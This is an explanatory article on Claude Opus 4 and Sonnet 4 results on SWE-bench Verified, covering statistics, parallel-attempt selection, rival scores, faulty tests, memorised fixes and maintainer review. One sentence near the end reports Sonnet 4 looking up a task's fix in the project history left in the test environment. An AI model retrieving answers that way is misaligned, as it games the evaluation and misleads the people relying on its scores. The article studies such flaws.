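# Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Verified, May 2025

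## The benchmark and the scores of about 72%

SWE-bench Verified is an AI programming benchmark made up of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. A model receives one report and the project's code, and must change the code to fix the problem. A program then runs tests on the changed code, and the score is the share of the 500 tasks on which all the tests pass. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, and AI companies soon routinely quoted their scores on it when they launched a model.

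Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025 at its first developer conference, as Axios reported in *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown*. In *Introducing Claude 4* (2025), Anthropic reported that Opus 4 scored 72.5% on SWE-bench Verified and Sonnet 4 scored 72.7%. Anthropic called Opus 4 the best coding model in the world and cited the benchmark in support, although Sonnet 4 scored 0.2 percentage points higher. Opus 4 was the larger model and cost five times as much, at $15 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and $75 per million output tokens, compared with $3 and $15 for Sonnet 4.

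Both numbers are single-attempt (pass@1) scores, meaning the model submits one patch, or set of code changes, per task. Anthropic also reported scores of about 80% using several attempts per task and a step for choosing among them. Newer models have since passed these scores, and Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists several from 2026 that solve at least 90% of the tasks at every difficulty level.

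### From 2,294 tasks to 500

Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues published the original SWE-bench in 2023. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, according to the benchmark's site. The researchers collected the tasks automatically from GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. Users report problems as "issues", and programmers propose changes as "pull requests", which maintainers merge if they accept them. The researchers kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. Each one provides everything needed for a task: the issue is the problem statement, the code from before the change is the starting point, the merged change is the reference fix, and the tests are used to check solutions.

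Automatic collection let in tasks that no one could fairly solve. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue in which a user complained that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored a certain setting. The tests for that task required a deprecation warning with exact wording, which the programmers had chosen in the pull request discussion. The model is never given that discussion.

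OpenAI therefore hired 93 developers with Python experience to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers reviewing each task. Each developer graded, from 0 to 3, how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI was deliberately strict. It used the worst of the three grades and dropped every task with a 2 or a 3, along with any task in which a developer had flagged another major fault. Unclear issues affected 38.3% of the tasks and unfair tests affected 61.1%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks in total, which left roughly 540. From these it took as many as it could of the tasks that would need more than an hour, then filled the remaining places at random.

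OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 16% of the original benchmark. Part of the increase came from the screened set's larger share of short, easier tasks. But scores also rose within the separate bands of difficulty, most clearly in the two easiest. This is what one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones, although it missed some faulty tests.

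### What the 500 tasks contain

Most of the tasks are small repairs. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) analysed the benchmark for the research group Epoch AI. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites, and over 80% come from the five largest projects together. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain also cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as reorganisation of existing code.

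The developers who screened the tasks also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to complete each one. The table combines Vals AI's count of tasks in each time band with Brand and Denain's figures for the average size of the reference fix.

| Estimated time | Tasks | Share | Lines changed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 52% | 14 |
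| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | under 1% | not given |

Weighted by the number of tasks, the average is 13 or 14 lines per fix. The times are guesses, and they assume an engineer who already knows the code. METR, an organisation that measures how long tasks take people, had engineers work on four tasks from the shortest band, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The guesses are plausibly too low, but four tasks are too few to correct the whole scale, and nobody recorded how well those engineers knew the projects.

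### One task from issue to verdict

The task django__django-11451 is one of the easier ones, with a fix only two lines long. Django includes the code that logs users in to a website. A site can use several "authentication backends", modules that each check one kind of credential, and Django tries them in turn. In June 2019 the developer Aymeric Augustin (2019), in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, reported that the standard backend did unnecessary work when a visitor's credentials were meant for another backend. Even without a username, it searched the database for a user whose name was blank, though no such user can exist, and then ran the password hasher, which is slow. Augustin suggested a shortcut, and two days after the report the maintainers merged the fix as pull request 11451, which gave the task its number.

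The model receives the text of that issue and the Django code as it stood before the fix. It gets neither the tests nor the discussion around the pull request. It has to find the function, in a file named `backends.py`, edit it and submit the result. The reference fix appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the announcement in which the company stopped reporting the benchmark because of faulty tests and contamination (tasks or solutions in a model's training data). It adds this:

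```
+        if username is None or password is None:
+            return
```

Augustin's issue already contained both lines. Some critics regard such hints as leaked solutions. Brand and Denain disagree, arguing that good bug reports often propose a fix and many projects ask for one. The model still has to put the lines in the right place. On a site that identifies its users by email address, code may pass the address to the function as `email` and leave `username` empty. The function first copies the address into the username variable, and the reference fix comes after that step. If a model inserted the same two lines before that step, the function would return without copying the address, and the login would fail.

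The fix must then pass two sets of tests. The hidden tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. The regression tests passed before the fix and must still pass after it. Debian's copy of Django's *test_auth_backends.py*, from the later version 4.2, has examples of both kinds, though the benchmark's own list for this task may differ in detail.

- `test_authentication_without_credentials` matches the issue. It attempts a login with no credentials, with only a username and with only a password, and each time it requires zero database queries and zero runs of the hasher. The old code fails. So does a patch that checks only for a missing username, which is all that the issue's title mentions, because a username without a password would still trigger a query.
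- `test_authentication_timing` guards older behaviour. It requires the hasher to run exactly once whether or not the user exists, so that an outsider cannot discover valid usernames by timing the replies. A patch that skipped the hasher too eagerly would break it.
- Another older test passes an address under the name `email`, with no `username`, and would catch the two lines in the wrong place.

A single failure in either set means that the task counts as unsolved. There is no partial credit, and no human reads the patch.

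### Anthropic's setup

A language model on its own only produces text. To work on a project, it needs a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and instructions, carries out its commands and returns the results. Anthropic used a minimal scaffold for the Claude 4 models, with two tools, one for running commands in bash, the standard Linux command line, and one for editing files.

The company had described this scaffold more fully in an earlier engineering post about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 49%. The prompt suggests an approach but doesn't enforce it, and the loop runs until the model stops or fills its context window, the 200,000 tokens of text it can take in at once. To edit a file, the model specifies the text to replace and the new text. The tool makes the change only if the old text occurs exactly once in the file; otherwise it returns an error and the model can try again. In a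 typical run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet explored the project, wrote a small script to reproduce the bug, changed the code and ran the script again, in 12 steps. Other successful runs took hundreds of turns. The model could not check its work against the hidden tests, so it often stopped as if it had succeeded when its patch had failed.

Anthropic tested Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 without the "planning tool" it had given their predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also ran the benchmark without extended thinking, the mode in which the models reason at length before they answer. For each benchmark in the announcement, Anthropic published the higher of the scores with and without that mode. If it tried both on SWE-bench Verified, choosing the higher score may have raised the result slightly.

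Anthropic scored the new models on all 500 tasks. This had not been the usual practice, because some tasks fail for technical reasons on some computers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score covered 489 tasks, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, and OpenAI's scores covered 477.

### What the figures can bear

A score on 500 tasks is an estimate of how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind. If each task counts as an independent draw, the standard error of Opus 4's score is

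√(0.725 × 0.275 / 500) ≈ 0.020,

or 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval then runs from about 68.6% to 76.4%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since tasks from one project resemble each other and so many come from Django.

The two models' scores differ by 0.2 points, which is one task. Both models attempted the same 500 tasks, so a comparison should count only those that one model solved and the other did not. If each model had a single run, Sonnet 4 solved one more of these tasks than Opus 4, say 31 to 30. A coin tossed 61 times cannot split more evenly than that. The same holds for any other odd number, so the p-value is exactly 1 and the scores provide no evidence that either model was better.

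The scores of 72.5% and 72.7% are almost certainly averages over multiple runs. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so the score from a single run must be a multiple of 0.2%. Solving 362 tasks gives 72.4%, 363 gives 72.6% and 364 gives 72.8%, while scores of 72.5% and 72.7% would require 362.5 and 363.5 tasks. The announcement doesn't give the number of runs, but two or ten could produce these averages, as could three after rounding.

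Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report on the two models, does give a run count for a smaller test. Anthropic ran each model 10 times on 42 tasks estimated to take more than an hour each. Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 tasks (40%) and Sonnet 4 solved 15.4 (37%). Both did far worse than on the full set, and here Opus 4 came out ahead. With so few tasks, the standard error of a score can reach 7.5 points, so a 3-point lead also means little.

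Averaging removes only some of the error. Let V be the variance, across tasks, of the model's chance of solving a task, and let W be the average amount of luck within a task, that is, the mean of p(1 − p) where p is that chance. With R runs the variance of the average score is

(V + W/R) / 500.

More runs reduce the second term but not the first, because rerunning the same 500 tasks gives no information about other tasks. For a single run, V + W equals 0.725 × 0.275, the value used in the calculation above. The standard error of an averaged score is therefore at most 2 points, as long as the tasks are independent.

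Chance variation between runs on the same tasks shows up on the benchmark's public leaderboard. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) reproduces two entries from the day of the release, with Opus 4 at 73.2% and Sonnet 4 at 72.4%. In the announcement, Sonnet 4 had the higher score. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) gives the same figure for Opus 4. The leaderboard scores correspond to exactly 366 and 362 solved tasks, which is consistent with single runs. Both entries are labeled "tools", which seems to mean Anthropic's own scaffold, because an older entry with that label shows the 49% that Anthropic had published for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

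Changing the scaffold made much more difference than changing the model. On the same list, Sonnet 4 scored 66.6% in SWE-agent and 70.4% in OpenHands, both open-source scaffolds, and 76.8% in a system from the software company EPAM. The SWE-agent result is about 30 tasks fewer than Anthropic announced for Sonnet 4. Some of the stronger systems may try a task more than once before they submit, which would give them an advantage in this comparison.

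## Parallel attempts and the comparison with OpenAI and Google

At launch, Anthropic also published higher scores, labelled "high compute", of 79.4% for Opus 4 and 80.2% for Sonnet 4. Running several attempts and submitting one is usually called parallel test-time compute. "Test time" means when a model is being used rather than trained.

### How Anthropic chose one patch from several

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so two runs on the same issue may open different files and end in different patches. Anthropic described its procedure in three steps:

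1. The model makes several attempts at the task in parallel.
2. A filter discards every patch that breaks the regression tests visible in the project's code.
3. An "internal scoring model" picks the best of the remaining patches.

Anthropic compared the second step to Agentless, a system that Xia and colleagues published in 2024. Agentless retrieves code that looks relevant, has the model propose many edits in one go, and then chooses the best one, as SWE-bench (2025) explained in a post about GPT-5. The model doesn't explore the project step by step.

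In the Django login task, the filter would remove a patch that skipped the password hasher in too many cases. It would keep one that checked only for a missing username, and the scoring model would have to rank the complete patch above it without access to the hidden tests. For maths problems, a simpler method is to submit the answer that most attempts agree on. But correct patches rarely match line for line, which is presumably why Anthropic used a scoring model.

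The procedure added 6.9 points to Opus 4's score and 7.5 to Sonnet 4's, or roughly 35 and 38 tasks out of 500. The share of failed tasks fell by about a quarter, from 27.5% to 20.6% for Opus 4 and from 27.3% to 19.8% for Sonnet 4.

Anthropic did not disclose how many attempts it ran, what they cost or how it built the scoring model. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Benchmark*, a comparison of models from mid-2025, Sonnet 4 cost an average of $1.24 per task. At that rate, ten attempts at each of the 500 tasks would cost about $6,200, not counting the scoring. Opus 4 would cost five times as much if it used the same number of tokens.

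Outsiders could not repeat the procedure without the scoring model, and the two high-compute scores did not appear on the benchmark's public leaderboard, so the only evidence for them is Anthropic's own report. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* lists the best entry there in June 2025 as 75.2%, from TRAE, a system that combined Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic did follow the benchmark's basic rule, since it submitted one patch per task and used no information from the hidden tests. A software company with a good test suite and a good scoring model could use the same procedure.

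### The difference from pass@k

AI companies also publish pass@k scores, which can look similar. Pass@k is the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is correct, and nobody has to know which one. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a task and makes three independent attempts. The chance that at least one is correct is

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936,

or about 94%. Now suppose that, whenever there is a correct patch, a selector finds it 80% of the time. The chance of submitting a correct patch is then 0.936 × 0.80 ≈ 0.75. Choosing one of the three at random would give 60%, the same as a single attempt. In this example the selector gains 15 points of a possible 34.

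Repeated attempts help much less than this formula predicts, because they aren't independent. Six days before the Claude 4 launch, OpenAI released codex-1, a version of its o3 model trained further for software engineering. *Your Robot Dev Team*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that codex-1 solved 72.1% of the tasks in one try and 83.8% in eight. If it had a 72.1% chance on every task and its attempts were independent, it would fail all eight attempts on only about 1 task in 27,000 (0.279⁸). It actually failed all eight on 16.2% of the tasks, or about 77 of the 477 that OpenAI used.

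The reason is that tasks differ in difficulty, and all attempts at a task share that difficulty. If p is the model's chance of solving a particular task, then pass@k is the average over all tasks of

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A task with p close to zero adds almost nothing to this average, even when k is large. Extra attempts therefore don't help when the model misreads an issue every time, or when a task's tests reject valid solutions. Codex-1's two scores would fit if it had an 86% chance of solving each of 83.8% of the tasks and no chance of solving the rest. In that case, a second attempt would raise the score to 82%, and the next six would add less than two points. Real tasks are surely more varied, so the gains would come more slowly.

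In the same comparison, OpenAI's o3 scored 69.7% with one try and 83.6% with eight. It was 2.4 points behind codex-1 with one try but almost level with eight. This suggests the extra training mostly made codex-1 more reliable on tasks that o3 could already solve some of the time.

Codex-1's 83.8% counts a problem as solved if any of eight patches passes the hidden tests, while Sonnet 4's 80.2% counts only the patch a selector chose without seeing those tests, so the higher score is not a better result. Sonnet 4's pass@k for the number of attempts Anthropic ran must be at least 80.2%, because the selector could only choose a correct patch if one of those attempts had produced it.

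### Scores from OpenAI and Google

The table gives the scores the companies reported for their main coding models in spring 2025, along with a later set from Google. For the scores in the middle column, the company ran several attempts and submitted one patch.

| Model | Single attempt | Several attempts, one submitted | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 80.2% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 79.4% | – |
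| codex-1 | 72.1% | – | 83.8% |
| o3 | 69.1% | – | 83.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May preview | – | 63.2% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, later version | 59.6% | 67.2% | – |

The 69.1% score for o3 comes from its original release in April, while its pass@8 score comes from the comparison in which it scored 69.7% on the first try.

Google's May figure of 63.2% appears beside o3's 69.1% in the results table of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), with no label for the number of attempts. The notes give pass@1 as the default for Gemini scores unless indicated otherwise. But according to a separate note, Google's scaffold for this benchmark drew "multiple trajectories", meaning several complete attempts, and had the model re-score them using its own judgement. Comparing 63.2% with Sonnet 4's 72.7% therefore sets several attempts against one and understates Anthropic's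 lead.

Google's later technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), lists single-attempt and multiple-attempt scores separately. The single-attempt setting permits no parallel test-time compute, while the multiple-attempts setting allows the system to select among candidate answers. Sonnet 4 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13.1 points with one attempt and by 13.0 with several. Selection removed 19% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures, a somewhat smaller share than Anthropic's procedure removed. It helped the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash more, raising its score from 48.9% to 60.3%, slightly above Pro's single-attempt score.

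Even the single-attempt scores come from different setups. Anthropic ran its models without extended thinking. OpenAI (2025) ran o3 at "high" reasoning effort, which lets the model reason for longer, with a context window of 256,000 tokens. The larger window improved o3's result by less than 1% and the smaller o4-mini's by about 3%. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) explains that codex-1 ran at medium effort with 192,000 tokens, which made its test closer to the product customers received. Google warned that the companies' scores "aren't directly comparable" because each used its own scaffold and infrastructure.

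### The 23 tasks that OpenAI left out

OpenAI's scores cover 477 tasks, because the other 23 would not run on its computers. If s is a model's score on the 477, its score on all 500 must lie between

477s / 500 and (477s + 23) / 500.

The lower limit assumes that the model would fail all 23 missing tasks, and the upper limit assumes that it would solve them all. The ranges are 68.8% to 73.4% for codex-1, 65.9% to 70.5% for o3, and 52.1% to 56.7% for GPT-4.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* also gives 52.1% as a conservative version of GPT-4.1's score.

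Both Claude scores lie inside codex-1's range, so Anthropic's lead over codex-1 is not established. Codex-1 solved about 344 of its 477 tasks. Solving 20 of the 23 missing tasks would put it ahead of Sonnet 4, and solving 19 would put it ahead of Opus 4. If it solved them at the same rate as the rest, it would solve 16 or 17 and stay at 72.1%, two or three tasks behind the Claude models. That difference is far too small to be meaningful given a standard error of up to 2 points.

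The missing tasks are not a random sample, however. Seven of the 23 come from matplotlib, a charting library that supplies only 34 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, while two come from Django, which supplies 231. It is unclear whether this helped or hurt OpenAI's models. Epoch AI similarly excluded 16 tasks that did not run reliably on its systems, and checked the effect. At least one model had solved 11 of those tasks in other tests, and leaving out all 16 changed GPT-5 mini's score by only 0.1 points. The missing tasks probably changed OpenAI's scores by much less than the maximum possible.

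The missing tasks matter less for o3. Even if it solved all 23, it would score 70.5%, 2 points below Opus 4. A lead of that size could still come from chance or from differences between the scaffolds.

### Tests with the same scaffold

SWE-bench's developers set up a "bash only" leaderboard to compare models without the companies' own scaffolds. Many systems on their main leaderboard add retrieval, repeated attempts or a review step, which makes it hard to tell how much the model contributes. On the bash-only leaderboard, every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop in which the model issues one shell command at a time and receives the result. Each task has a budget of $3 and a limit of 250 steps.

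Vals AI ran its own comparison in SWE-agent, a fuller scaffold with tools for searching and editing files. It allowed up to 150 steps per task and used each provider's default settings, except for a higher limit on output length. The table shows the companies' single-attempt scores, the bash-only results and, in the last column, the Vals AI results. The bash-only figures come from *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study of the benchmark's tests that reproduces the leaderboard.

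| Model | Company's own score | Bash-only leaderboard | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 67.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | 64.8% | 65.0% |
| o3 | 69.1% | 58.4% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.6% | 53.6% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | – | 47.4% |

The Gemini row mixes two versions, since the leaderboard tested the May preview and the 59.6% is the later model's score. At least one entry in the reproduced leaderboard is also doubtful. It lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 10.2%, but *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, gives 52.8% for the same model in mini-SWE-agent. The Claude 4 entries look sound because they fit SWE-bench's August 2025 description of Opus 4 as still unbeaten and GPT-5 as level with Sonnet 4. GPT-5 has 65.0% in the reproduced list.

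Every model scored lower than its maker had announced, and the Claude models stayed ahead of the models from OpenAI and Google. Sonnet 4 led GPT-4.1 by about 18 points both in the companies' own figures and in the Vals AI test. Its lead over o3 was 3.6 points in the companies' figures, 6.4 on the bash-only leaderboard and 15.2 at Vals AI. Some of o3's drop at Vals AI may come from the default settings, because OpenAI had tested it at high effort. o3 may also have relied more on the tools that OpenAI gave it. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that the Claude models were better than o3 at this kind of task, but not of how much better.

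Opus 4 beat Sonnet 4 by 2.8 points on the bash-only leaderboard, reversing the order in Anthropic's announcement, even though Opus 4's higher price uses up the $3 budget faster. The gap is 14 tasks and could be due to chance.

A shared scaffold can still give some models an advantage. Epoch AI notes that the bash-only prompt is similar to the one Anthropic uses for its own models on this benchmark, which may favour Claude. A basic scaffold can also lower models' scores. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, the scores of the models it retested rose significantly. Vals AI acknowledged that a better scaffold might exist for any given model, but chose a standard one to treat them all alike.

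Neither comparison shows whether the Claude models outperform codex-1, their closest competitor. The bash-only leaderboard has no entry for codex-1. OpenAI offered the model through its Codex product and released only a smaller version, based on o4-mini, for developers to use in their own software, so outsiders could not easily test codex-1 in another scaffold.

### A different kind of coding test

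Anthropic called Opus 4 the world's best coding model, citing its results on SWE-bench and on Terminal-bench, which tests work on the command line. Opus 4 did not lead on Aider Polyglot, in which models solve programming exercises in several languages by editing source files, with one retry. In Google's later report, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.2% and o3 79.6%, ahead of Opus 4 at 72.0% and Sonnet 4 at 61.3%. When Anthropic launched the Claude 4 models, o3 led, because the May preview of Gemini had scored at most 76.5%.

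These exercises are short and self-contained, so a model doesn't have to navigate a large project or decide which of hundreds of files to change, which is much of what SWE-bench Verified requires. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored almost 11 points apart on the exercises, although their SWE-bench Verified scores were nearly the same.

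## What a solved task shows about programming work

The screened issues in SWE-bench Verified are more clearly defined than most requests that engineers receive, as Brand and Denain point out, so a score of 72% doesn't mean that a model can fix 72% of the bug reports a programmer meets. For the score to mean that, the tests would also have to separate good patches from bad ones, the model would have to work out its fixes instead of remembering them, and the projects' maintainers would have to accept the result.

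### Tests that reject good patches

Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025 that 5–10% of the tasks were faulty. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best systems on the leaderboard had solved. Fourteen (35%) were invalid because the issue was unclear or the tests were too restrictive. Applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved gives 10%. They were deliberately strict, counting one task as faulty because the issue described a problem with negative hours while the tests also checked negative minutes.

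OpenAI found more faults in an audit it published in February 2026. It chose 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. If any engineer reported a fault, another team checked it. OpenAI concluded that 82 of these tasks (59.4%) had serious faults. That is 16.4% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 tasks are all sound.

Most of the disagreement is about how often a hard task is faulty. At Brand and Denain's rate of 35%, 48 of OpenAI's 138 tasks would be faulty, which is close to the pair's upper estimate of 10% of the benchmark. OpenAI's method was more likely to catch a fault because a report from one of six reviewers was enough to start a second check.

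OpenAI classed the tests of 49 tasks as too narrow, meaning they require details of the reference fix that a valid solution doesn't need. One comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code that includes a program for drawing class diagrams. A user filed an issue asking for the diagrams to show the types declared in the code. The reference fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by that name, which doesn't appear in the issue. If a model displays the types correctly but names its helper something else, the import fails and none of the tests in that file run.

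Another 26 tasks had tests that were too wide, because they check behaviour that the issue doesn't describe. SymPy, a library for algebra, has a function that looks for whole numbers x satisfying

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p),

that is, numbers whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, then x = 0 is a solution, and a user reported that the function left it out. The merged change fixed this problem together with two others, and also made the function work when p is not prime. The model receives only the report about the missing zero, but the tests cover all three issues. OpenAI's models often made the requested repair and then failed on the rest.

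Faults like these make a score too low. Opus 4 solved about 362 tasks. If it failed all 82 tasks that OpenAI considers faulty, it solved 87% of the other 418. With Brand and Denain's estimates, the same calculation gives 76% to 81%. Opus 4 probably passed some of the faulty tasks, so its rate on the sound ones would be lower than these figures.

### Tests that accept bad patches

Tests can also miss mistakes. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests and ran them on patches that had already passed. Where a patch behaved differently from the reference fix, two of the researchers examined it by hand. They found that 26 of the 500 tasks (5.2%) had insufficient tests. They also fixed the program that reads the test results, because it had misread some logs. Together, these corrections exposed 169 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as correct and changed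 the rank of 24.4% of leaderboard entries.

One example from the wider SWE-bench collection concerns a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values and was supposed to handle missing data. The original test removed x and y from the same rows, so a patch could pass by dropping missing values from each list separately. When only an x value was missing, this left the lists with different lengths, and the patched function stopped with an error.

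The leaderboard in that study predates Claude 4. If Opus 4 had passed all 26 tasks with wrong patches, counting those patches as failures would lower its score by 5.2 points. The true effect could be larger, since GPT-4o's tests won't have exposed every weakness. The benchmark also runs only the tests in the files that the original change touched, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the project and still get credit.

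### Remembered fixes

The benchmark's issues and fixes were all public by 2023, well before Anthropic trained Claude 4. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of what the models remembered. The researchers gave each model an issue and the project's name, without any code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. The table shows how often the two Claude 4 models named a correct file.

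| Source of the issues | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73% | 71% |
| Other tasks in the original SWE-bench | 71% | 67% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 56% | 55% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 56% | 53% |

Even excluding issues that mention the file outright, Opus 4 scored 66% on SWE-bench Verified and 47% on the newer issues. General knowledge of the projects should help with old and new issues alike, so the gap suggests that the models had seen the older issues or their fixes. The newer issues may also be harder. But the 2024 screening explains little of the gap, because Opus 4 did almost as well on tasks from the original benchmark that are not in the screened set.

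In another test, the researchers deleted the functions that the reference fix changes and asked each model to write them. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in its answer also occur in the real code. The overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2% on the newer issues for Opus 4, and 27.6% and 16.5% for Sonnet 4.

Liang and colleagues also showed the models only the code just before a changed passage, without the issue, and had them continue it. Opus 4 reproduced at least one passage of the fix exactly on 31.6% of the tasks and Sonnet 4 on 21.4%, the two highest rates among eight models. Many fixes are only a few lines long, so some of these matches could be good guesses. The researchers did not run this test on newer issues, which would have shown how many were guesses.

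None of these tests measures how much memorization raised the benchmark scores, but they allow a rough limit. Opus 4 reproduced part of the fix on about 158 tasks. Even if it solved all of those, it must also have solved about 60% of the remaining 342. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives 65%. These limits assume that the test detected every fix the models had memorized, which is unlikely. However, Opus 4 reproduced about 50% more fixes than Sonnet 4 and scored no higher on the benchmark, so reproducing memorized fixes can't have been the main factor in the score.

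Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2026), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, found a larger gap for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. From the issue text alone, the models named every file in the reference fix on 65% and 63% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but on only 12% of issues from five other Python projects. The researchers left out Claude 4 because its training data ran to March 2025, later than its predecessor's, and because they considered a leak into the older model sufficient evidence.

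Part of that gap probably comes from the size of the fixes, since naming every file is easier when there is only one. When the researchers asked for at least one correct file, the results were 73% and 71% against 43% and 45%. When they also supplied a list of the project's files, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found at least one correct file on 84% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and on 87% of a set of issues from January 2025. So with the list, the model could match new issues to files about as well as old ones.

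OpenAI tested three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the reference fix, and had it question the three models for up to 15 turns to see what they could reproduce. All three reproduced details of some tasks. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks affected.

Given little more than a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the fix, a small change to the rule for valid usernames in Django, with the correct line numbers. For another task, Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library. The fix deletes those lines, so they were already in Astropy's code before it. The quotation shows that Opus 4.5 had memorized some of the project's code, but not necessarily the solution.

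GPT-5.2 recalled the fix for the Django login task. OpenAI describes the model's answer as the exact reference fix, but GPT-5.2 put the fix's two lines too early in the function, where they would have broken logins by email.

Memory can still help a model solve a faulty task. One Django task requires an `edit_only` parameter, which the issue doesn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. This task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had thought them nearly impossible.

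In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) tried to separate recall from reasoning by giving Claude Opus 4.6 each of nine tasks in five independent sessions. On the login task and the username task, the model returned identical patches every time, within six seconds and without any analysis. The patches worked even though the model had not seen the project's code. On the Astropy task from OpenAI's examples, the model reasoned through the problem first, and its patches varied. Nine tasks are too few to estimate how common recall is, but they show that a model may recall the fix for one task and still reason through another.

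A model could also find some answers directly, because some of the benchmark's task environments contained the project's later history, including the fix. Sonnet 4 looked up the fix in at least one run. The maintainers have since repaired this flaw, but it is not known whether it affected Anthropic's own scores.

### Whether maintainers would accept the patch

A patch can pass every test and still be one that no project would want. For a study published in March 2026, METR recruited four active maintainers to review 296 patches from Epoch AI's runs of the benchmark. Two of them maintain scikit-learn, one maintains Sphinx and one maintains pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks. The patches were written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

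The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR did not tell them who had written it. They knew the patches had passed automated tests but couldn't run tests themselves, and METR asked them to overlook the lack of new tests, which projects normally require.

METR also submitted 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

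Even after this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers' reviews were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. METR got very similar results with a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

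Opus 4 had 60 patches that passed the tests, about 63% of the tasks in the sample. The maintainers accepted barely more of its patches than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. But more of Opus 4's patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality, for instance because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. This improvement counts in full toward the benchmark score, although a maintainer would still send those patches back.

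METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Opus 4's was 35 minutes based on the tests and 4 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. The exact values are uncertain because most of the tasks fall into two narrow bands of difficulty, so METR had to extrapolate. METR is more confident that horizons based on the tests are much longer than those based on the maintainers' judgments.

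The models got one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors can revise a patch after reviewers comment on it. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems. The study therefore measures how much work is left after the first submission. If half of Opus 4's passing patches were acceptable, its 72.5% score would correspond to finishing about 36% of tasks on the first attempt, on a scale where the human fixes score 100%.

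METR's main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject any patch that fails the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and they found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that 59.4% of the hard tasks were seriously faulty. Chance alone doesn't explain the difference, since a 95% confidence interval for one in 27 reaches only about 19%.

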